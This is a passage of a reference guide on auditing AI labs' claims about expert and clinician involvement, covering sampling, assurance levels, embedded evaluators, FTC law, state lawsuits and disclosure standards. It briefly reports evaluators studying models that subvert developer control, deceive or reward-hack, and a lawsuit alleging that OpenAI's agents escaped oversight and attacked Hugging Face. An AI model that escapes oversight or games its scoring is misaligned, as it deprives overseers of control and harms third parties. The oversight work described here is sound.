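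Tracing works best when the auditor does it in both directions. The auditor can take a sample of experts' replies and look for them in the training data, which shows how much of the experts' work the lab used. The auditor can also take training data that the lab credits to experts and look for each item's author, which shows whether experts wrote it. A lab that used all 500 replies its clinicians wrote, but also credited them with 5,000 that a model wrote, would pass the first check and fail the second.

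Finding a reply in the training data doesn't show that it made a difference, since 500 replies among a million may have little effect. The auditor could ask whether the lab ever trained a version without those replies and, if so, look at the results.

The auditor should choose whom to interview from the roster of experts, including people who quit, and the lab should release them in writing from their confidentiality agreements. The most useful questions are what each expert recommended and what happened next. The auditor can check the answers against dated drafts and internal messages, which reporters usually can't see.

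An auditor needs the prompts, the taxonomy, the grader and both versions of the model to rerun the headline evaluation. The auditor can repeat the lab's procedure to check whether the figure is reproducible, and have clinicians with no ties to the lab rate the same responses to check whether other experts would agree with it. If two clinicians each rated all 1,814 responses from OpenAI's October 2025 comparison, at five minutes per response, they would need about 300 hours in total. That would cost $39,000 to $54,000 at the rates in Mercor's listing for physicians.

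OpenAI's figure of a 65 to 80 percent reduction would be harder to check because it came from real conversations. The auditor would have to work inside OpenAI's systems to protect users' privacy, and OpenAI may no longer have all the conversations.

### How many files to check

Suppose 5 percent of the experts' files are faulty. The chance that a randomly chosen file is sound is 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are sound is:

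0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

An auditor who checks 59 random files and finds no faults can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of all the files are faulty. With 58 files, the chance of finding no faults if 5 percent were faulty would be 5.1 percent, just over the 5 percent allowed. The 3/n rule used for red-teaming approximates this calculation.

If the auditor expects a few faults, the sample has to be larger from the start:

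| Faults found | Files needed to conclude that fewer than 5% are faulty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

If the auditor found one faulty file in a sample of 59, they could conclude only that fewer than about 8 percent of all the files are faulty. To show that fewer than 1 percent are faulty, the auditor would need to check 299 files and find no faults.

The required sample size depends little on the length of the full list unless the list is short. A sample of 59 is enough for 700,000 ratings, and 47 is enough for a roster of 170 people. Who draws the sample matters much more. The calculation doesn't apply if the lab chooses the 59 files, and even a random sample can't reveal anything about people the lab left off the roster.

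For a claim about training, it is also better for the auditor to sample ratings than people, by drawing 59 ratings at random and checking the license of whoever made each one. A few people may have made most of the ratings. If 12 of 260 physicians were unqualified, they would be under 5 percent of the group. But if the busiest 26 physicians made 80 percent of the ratings in equal shares, and all 12 were among them, those 12 would have made 37 percent of the ratings.

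### How far to trust an audit

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, cover audits of a lab's safety and security in general.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal documents | The system has no glaring problems | Practice may differ from the documents; the lab may be hiding something | $300,000–$600,000 |
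| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs and training data, interviews across teams | The lab followed its stated practices in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, data and relevant messages | The findings are very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
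| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several audit teams | The findings hold even if the lab tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as already achievable and AAL-2 as possible by mid-2026, given enough investment. It estimates that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but calls both estimates uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

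They don't apply the levels to claims about experts, but the access at each level suggests the lowest one that would support each step:

| Audit step | Lowest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roster and contracts | AAL-1 | The lab can hand these over, but the auditor has to trust that they are complete |
| License checks | AAL-1 | Once the auditor has the names, public registers do the rest |
| Rating logs | AAL-2 | Auditors see samples of training and testing logs |
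| Tracing into data | AAL-2 | Auditors see parts of the training data; seeing all of it takes AAL-3 |
| Interviews | AAL-2 | Auditors interview staff in several departments; outside experts would need to be added |
| Rerunning the evaluation | AAL-2 | Auditors reproduce internal tests and check that they have the model that users get |

An AAL-2 audit is probably enough to check most claims about experts. A lab is much more likely to exaggerate its experts' role than to forge thousands of rating logs, and auditors at this level can detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. Ruling out forgery would take AAL-3 or higher. An audit of a single claim should cost far less than the table suggests, though the auditor couldn't call it an AAL-2 audit of the company.

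### The assessors now inside the labs

Outside evaluators began working inside the two best-known labs in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR. The team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* [roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"]). Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks.

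A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their terms differ in scope and in what each assessor can publish. The details below come from the parties' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

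| Assessor | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture; METR can say publicly whether it finds them justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
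| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor for it | OpenAI's general terms, which include redactions and disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored); six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
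| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

None of these scopes mentions mental health, medical behavior or the use of experts. METR's brief at Anthropic is broad enough to let it examine a claim about clinicians, but the reviews listed in METR's *Updates* up to November 2026 concern subjects such as automated AI research, misalignment and monitoring. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

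Transluce would be a natural choice to go further, because it has already tested how models from several labs respond to people in crisis. It plans a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but that too is meant to cover alignment evaluations.

In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI listed its physician network and its Expert Council as advisory groups, separate from third-party assessments. That seems right, since advisers can't independently audit their own influence.

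The current arrangements show that auditing expert involvement is practical. METR's first assessment of this kind at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data such as headcount and computing power. Checking the work of 170 clinicians should be no harder.

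Hospitals and universities have people who could judge the clinical side. The Mount Sinai AI Assurance Lab, for example, validates medical AI using simulated clinical workflows and continuous monitoring, and lists its partners as the health system's own departments, startups, pharmaceutical companies and academic institutions. There seems to be no public example of a clinical assurance lab auditing a general-purpose chatbot with the developer's cooperation. Transluce's crisis evaluation is probably the closest, but it tested how models behave, not how experts shaped them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form a consortium. A clinical lab could rate the model's responses while an AI evaluator traced the training data.

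### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can delay

An auditor who depends on the lab for money has a reason to be lenient. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its assessment at Anthropic, although labs give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties, and from AAL-3 upward they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

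A lab can also limit an audit by setting its scope. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least be able to see the limits.

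Some of the limits on auditors' access would be serious in an audit of expert influence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If psychiatrists' advice came too late to use, an engineer would probably say so on Slack.

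If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If the same rules covered clinicians, Apollo could publish a psychiatrist's claim that OpenAI had ignored her only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo had independent support, such as a document. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

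OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers. There is much less reason to delay a finding that a lab overstated its experts' role, because the lab can't change what already happened. Labs also replace models quickly, and if the delay lasts until the next model comes out, the lab can dismiss the finding as outdated.

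Social ties, like money, can bias an auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no and argues that many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

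The concern that labs can revoke an auditor's access is hard to answer while they grant it voluntarily. Social ties between auditors and labs matter less for some parts of an expert audit than for others. A friendly auditor and a hostile one should get the same result from checking 59 licenses. They might disagree about whether a lab had a good reason to reject a psychiatrist's advice, so on that question the auditor should publish the evidence along with the verdict.

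### What labs want to keep confidential

Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These concerns are real, but withholding evidence can leave readers with little beyond the auditor's word. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which depended on redacted material.

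A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information, saying it was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Auditors can make redactions easier to trust by describing each one. In a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) counted five redactions and judged whether Anthropic had labeled them properly. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public much.

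Most of what an expert audit would publish would help a competitor very little, such as the fact that 58 of 59 licenses were valid or that a lab used 12 percent of its clinicians' replies in training. The roster of experts, the users' conversations and perhaps the full taxonomy do need protection, but an auditor can examine them on the lab's premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will do at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should count it against a lab if it refuses access without a good reason. If a lab does not produce a log of its experts' ratings, for example, the auditor could report that the lab could not show that the rating work took place.

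## What courts, regulators and statutes can bring into the open

Auditors see only what a lab agrees to show them, but courts and regulators can demand other records and penalize the lab for false claims. They would mostly apply ordinary advertising law to claims about expert involvement.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be true or false. A lab that advertises a 65 percent fall in bad replies therefore needs the measurements before it publishes the claim. A test run a month later would not meet this requirement, even if its results supported the claim.

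If a company says what kind of evidence supports its claim, such as ratings by physicians, it needs at least that evidence. If it doesn't say, the FTC decides how much evidence it needs by weighing factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. People who rely on a chatbot during a suicidal crisis could come to serious harm, so a lab would need strong evidence to claim that its model handles such conversations safely.

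The FTC can treat a literally true sentence as deceptive, because it considers what a reasonable consumer would take the sentence to mean. Many readers of the opening sentence of OpenAI's October 2025 announcement would probably conclude that the 170 experts caused the 65 to 80 percent reduction, or at least measured it, although the clinicians' own ratings gave smaller figures. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that consumers are likely to read the sentence that way and that this reading matters to their choices.

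The FTC also publishes guides on endorsements, including a section on experts, 16 CFR 255.3. Anyone an ad presents as an expert must have the relevant qualifications and must have used them to examine or test the product as thoroughly as someone in their field normally would to reach the ad's conclusion. The guides aren't binding rules, but they explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deception. In one of their examples, a hearing aid ad calls its endorser "Doctor". Viewers will assume the endorser is a physician with substantial experience in hearing, so if not, the ad has to make the limits of the endorser's expertise clear.

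By the same logic, a lab should be careful about calling family doctors "mental health experts". But a headcount may not be an endorsement, since a lab that says it worked with 170 people isn't necessarily saying they approve of the result. A named expert who praises a feature in a launch post is much closer to an endorser. Outsiders can ask what that expert tested before giving the quote, and whether the lab pays them. The guides call for companies to disclose ties that consumers wouldn't expect and that would affect how much weight they give the endorsement.

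### The DoNotPay case

In September 2024, the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and said it would replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. According to the FTC, DoNotPay hadn't tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and hadn't hired or retained any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

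The FTC finalized a settlement in early 2025 that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company also had to stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. Because the company settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC was right about the missing tests.

A case against a large AI lab would be harder because OpenAI, Google and Meta can almost certainly show that some clinicians took part, whereas DoNotPay allegedly had no lawyers checking its work. The FTC would have to argue that the clinicians did too little to justify the impression the lab gave. Still, the DoNotPay case suggests that outsiders would do well to ask what evidence a lab had on the date of its claim. A lab can ignore a journalist who asks this much more easily than it could ignore the FTC.

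The FTC can also demand information without accusing a company of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. The answers go to the agency, and the public may see only a summary.

### Which claims could be false

The claims below are specific enough for someone to check, except perhaps the last.

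| Claim | It would be false if | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts | Fewer took part, or some weren't qualified | Roster, licenses, payments |
| Meta collaborated with over 1,000 physicians to curate training data | Fewer took part, or their work went only into tests | Work logs, training data |
| OpenAI's physicians reviewed more than 700,000 responses | The true count is lower, or other people did some of the reviews | Rating logs |
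| Undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 percent | OpenAI's own measurements don't support the range | Data and calculations from October 2025 |
| Experts "informed" OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature | OpenAI never consulted them about it | Meeting notes, messages |

Advertising law unfortunately gives labs a reason to be vague about what experts did. Regulators can try to disprove exact numbers and tasks, but there is almost nothing to disprove in a phrase like "informed by experts". A cautious company lawyer might well recommend the vaguer phrase, even if the experts did a great deal.

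### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair practices, among other things. One alleged deception is OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

Much of the support for this concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also says that OpenAI's own framework for catastrophic risks required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by "post-PhD professionals" and outside auditors.

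OpenAI, by contrast, told the OECD that outside testers had red-teamed GPT-4o over several months. Both accounts could be true if outsiders tested early versions for months and OpenAI then rushed the final evaluation. Dated reports from the testers and records of OpenAI's fixes would show whether OpenAI had enough time before launch to act on the findings.

Florida also alleges that Altman told the board at a December 2022 meeting that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. If this account is right, the board exposed a false claim about expert review just by asking for documentation.

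These are only allegations. The Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". The complaint's account of the GPT-4o testing relies heavily on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

Florida doesn't mention the 170 mental health experts, or any other clinicians who advised OpenAI, in its factual allegations. It links GPT-4o to several of the deaths and delusions described in the complaint, including the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025, six months before OpenAI announced its work with the experts. Florida could therefore prove its claims about GPT-4o without showing whether clinicians improved GPT-5.

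In a written reply quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI focused on minors. It pointed to a more protective version of ChatGPT for them, an age-prediction tool, and parental controls.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, nearly the same allegation as Florida's. Nebraska is suing under two general laws, on consumer protection and deceptive trade, and a newer one on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Fortune notes that all the allegations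 may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that it is far from clear whether the current version is less dangerous.

This time OpenAI mentioned experts in its defense, saying it works with external experts who review its policies and the model's behavior (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In a longer version of the statement, in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company promises to "continue to work with experts to inform our work". It did not say how many experts there are, what they recommended or what changed. If OpenAI relies on these reviews in court, the states will have a strong argument for seeing the records.

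In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that July by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The case doesn't concern clinicians, but its legal theory is the closest to what a case about expert involvement would need. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested such models "under strict control and with constant oversight", while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. That assurance, like a claim that psychiatrists reviewed a model's training, describes how a company works internally rather than what its product does. California, too, makes its factual allegations on information and belief.

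### What discovery could force out

In a US civil case, each side can demand evidence relevant to the claims and defenses through a process called discovery, which reaches well beyond official reports. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the private diary of its president, Greg Brockman, became evidence, and Florida now quotes from it. Florida also cites former board member Tasha McCauley's testimony in that case that the board had little confidence it was getting honest information. None of the testimony Florida cites concerns clinicians' work on ChatGPT.

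A state or a private plaintiff with a claim about expert involvement could use the same tools:

| Tool | What to ask for | Part of the claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the lab | How many of the 170 experts did each task | Existence, amount |
| Document requests to the lab | Rating logs, drafts of the taxonomies, test results | Amount, influence, effect |
| Subpoena to a data vendor | Résumés, license checks, payments | Existence, competence, amount |
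| Sworn interview with a clinician | What she recommended and how the lab replied | Influence |
| Sworn interview with an engineer | Whether the ratings arrived before training ended | Influence |

The last two are especially valuable because a confidentiality agreement generally can't stop a psychiatrist from answering questions under a valid subpoena, though it may stop her from talking to a newspaper. But the lab can ask the court to keep her answers secret.

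Judges can limit which records a lab has to hand over. A judge may decide that the records of 170 clinicians have too little to do with a case about an earlier model, or would cost too much to produce. If a lab's lawyers hired a clinician to help them prepare for the lawsuit, her work for them may be protected from disclosure, but that protection shouldn't cover work she did earlier to train the model.

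The public may not see the records even if the lawyers get them. Courts often let companies mark documents as confidential, and most documents become public only if someone files them openly or uses them at trial. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation and says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so OpenAI has good reason to consider settling. The most useful documents could remain in lawyers' files if it settles early. States could make publication a condition of any settlement, but EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* doesn't list that among the main remedies Florida is seeking. Florida does want the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

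The public docket is worth checking even before a verdict, particularly for disputes over what a company must hand over, because lawyers on both sides often describe the documents while arguing about them. There are already dozens of private suits against OpenAI, and any of them could produce such a filing.

### What statutes require labs to disclose

Lawsuits look backward, usually after someone has come to harm. Some newer laws require regular disclosure, but few of the disclosures concern clinicians.

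| Law | When it applies | What it makes visible | To whom | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Since May 2025 | How licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing a mental health chatbot | The state, and a court if the company uses the defense | Existence, competence |
| California SB 243 | Since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | A companion chatbot's suicide protocol and number of crisis referrals | The public and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Effect, indirectly |
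| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | How far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks | The public | Existence, some of amount |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A large developer's approach to catastrophic risks, and serious incidents | The public and a new state office | Existence, at most |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Tests by qualified outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases | Existence, competence, effect |

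Utah's law comes closest to regulating claims about clinicians. It gives the supplier of a mental health chatbot a defense against certain legal claims if the supplier filed a written policy with the state and was following it at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must describe how the supplier ensures that licensed mental health therapists are involved in development and review, and how it tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterward.

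This last condition makes the law more useful than an ordinary disclosure rule. A policy saying that therapists review every update is weak evidence that they do. To use the defense, a company has to show that the therapists actually did the reviews, and for that it would need the sort of rating logs and dated comments that outsiders usually can't get.

However, the defense is optional, and the law covers only chatbots that the supplier presents as offering therapy or help with mental health conditions, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide such help. OpenAI could argue that a general assistant like ChatGPT falls outside this definition, though someone whom ChatGPT had counseled for months might disagree.

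California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and publish details of it on their websites. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, but the law doesn't require them to say whether a clinician helped write the protocol.

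The annual reports will be hard to interpret unless the state also knows how many conversations called for a referral. If referrals double, the chatbot may have become better at recognizing people in danger, or it may have started giving hotline numbers to anyone who seemed sad. But outsiders can use the published protocol right away to test whether the chatbot follows it. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which could lead to discovery about how the operator wrote its protocol.

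California's SB 53 applies to the most powerful models, and its main disclosure requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When these developers release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

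SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A lab could break this rule by inventing a panel of biologists to reassure people about biological weapons. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an invented panel of psychiatrists meant to reassure people about suicidal users, so the state would have to rely on general consumer protection law. This gap is large because more people probably talk to chatbots about suicide than about pathogens.

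New York's RAISE Act has a similar gap. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The shorter deadline could reveal a failure sooner, but not whether experts had warned the developer about it.

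The EU code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions, and to send their reports to the AI Office. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, so the code addresses competence more directly than the California or New York laws do. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it also mentions public mental health as an example of a further risk to consider. That gives the AI Office some basis for asking a lab about its clinicians, though the public may see only a summary of the answer.

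### Protection for people who speak out

A clinician or an employee may know that a lab's claim is misleading long before a regulator does. Whether they can safely say so depends on their status, where they work, whom they tell and what they report.

| Law | Who it protects | Whom they can tell | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Dangers from catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 |
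| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A supervisor or public body | Suspected violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Federal trade secrets law | Any individual, including contractors | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Suspected violations of law |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, self-employed people, contractors' staff | Internal channels, authorities and sometimes the public | Violations of the AI Act, since August 2026 |

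SB 53 would be little help to a psychiatrist who rated responses for three months through a data vendor. She isn't the lab's employee, and the subject of her report probably isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. New York's law has included individual contractors since 2022, so it could protect her if it applies to her contract. Federal trade secrets law shields her from trade secret liability for a confidential report, but it doesn't clearly protect her from losing future work.

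Her protection also depends on what she reports. New York and federal law are more likely to protect her if she says that the lab advertised 170 experts when only 40 did any work, which may be deceptive advertising, than if she says that the lab ignored her advice. Labs are generally free to disagree with their consultants, so ignoring her advice may not be illegal. In New York, though, she could also try to show that the ignored advice left users in specific and substantial danger.

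The three US laws mainly protect reports to officials, lawyers or people within the company, not interviews with journalists. OpenAI's contracts with outside testers require the testers to get written approval before publishing their work. A reporter who hears from a clinician in this position should suggest she speak to a lawyer before handing over any documents.

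## What a lab would have to disclose

Few laws require labs to describe what their experts did, but researchers have proposed several voluntary standards for what AI developers should publish. Most are based on two formats from the late 2010s. Datasheets document a dataset, and model cards document a model's intended uses and test results. The original datasheet template included a question about who collected the data and how much they were paid. Labs adopted the model card, which developed into the system card, but each lab still decides what its system cards include.

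### What the standards cover

The most detailed requirements concern the people who grade a model's answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. If humans grade the answers, the lab should give their qualifications and affiliations and, for full credit, say how many there were and how it recruited them. Other criteria cover who wrote the rubric, whether the grading was blind, how often graders agreed, and whether anyone checked an automated grader against experts. The paper's sample answer about graders is only three sentences long and describes five people with microbiology PhDs, their two hours of training, and their pay and conflicts of interest.

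Health researchers have similar guidelines. CHART applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice and covers how researchers judged the chatbot's answers. TRIPOD-LLM applies to medical studies of language models more broadly and covers how many people labeled the data, their background and experience, and how often they agreed. Both are meant for research papers, so a lab that announces results on its own website can ignore them.

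*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reports on AI evaluations explain how the company chose the evaluators, who paid them, what conflicts of interest they had, and whether they signed confidentiality agreements. These items are meant for evaluators, but they would apply equally well to clinicians who helped train a model.

Fewer standards cover training. TRIPOD-LLM has an item on alignment that covers who judged the model's responses and what instructions they were given. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, three of which concern new data that humans produced for training. Under these three, a developer should name its five largest sources of such data, publish the instructions it gave the workers, and describe their pay, location and labor protections.

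A lab could meet all three indicators without saying whether any of those workers was a doctor. The ranking is by volume, so a few thousand replies by psychiatrists would probably fall outside the top five. According to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a lab can earn the point for pay and protections by saying it doesn't know about them.

None of these standards has an item on expert advice that the lab rejected. The closest is STREAM's criterion on notable disagreements over what test results mean. It would cover a case where a biologist thought a model was more dangerous than the lab did, but not one where the lab rejected a psychiatrist's correction to a taxonomy.

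*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that forms and checklists duplicate effort and that few developers have adopted them. It tries to avoid forms by using software that gathers what developers and others have already published about a test and flags what is missing. The criticism is fair, but usually nothing is published about advice a lab refused, so software can't find it.

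### How well labs comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three researchers worked on STREAM, which came out a few months after the reports. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

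Leaving out information about experts can change how readers interpret a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests, and the new model did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

A lab can also run an easier version of a test that experts designed. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on SecureBio's virology test when each question had a single correct choice. On the harder version that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

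Evaluation reports include even less about the terms on which evaluators work. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds, and only three covered how the company selected them, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those three mostly described people who took the tests so that their results could be compared with the model's. Eight of 21 laws, standards and company policies required or recommended disclosing this kind of information.

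The average score on the Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the test got harder, since only nine indicators stayed the same. For disclosing how they acquired training data, OpenAI scored 8 percent, Anthropic 25 percent, and Google and Meta 33 percent each. OpenAI got no points on the three indicators about human-produced data, where its entries read "Not disclosed". The index assessed OpenAI on o3, not on the GPT-5 update that clinicians worked on. Five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they contract with to evaluate risks, and three, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published tests of how well their safety measures worked.

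Participation in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is voluntary, and companies have become less willing to take part. Of the companies contacted, 30 percent submitted a report, down from 74 percent the year before. But IBM scored 95 and earned every point on data and computing, where companies that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the others. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

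All these figures describe models that labs have since replaced, and newer system cards may do better. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum would still have done badly on STREAM's criteria for graders, if they applied to mental health. OpenAI wrote that models did the grading, but didn't name them or say whether anyone had compared them with clinicians. It published the clinicians' agreement rate and the number of test conversations only in the announcement, which doesn't count under STREAM because it is a separate document. The addendum would have done well on model versions, which it identifies by date.

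### A disclosure form

The form below is this reference's own, and no lab or standards body has adopted it. Its items on graders come mostly from STREAM, and its items on pay and conflicts of interest come mostly from Audit Cards. The items on training and refused advice fill the gaps described above. A hospital could require a completed form before buying a chatbot, and a reporter could send it to a lab as a list of questions.

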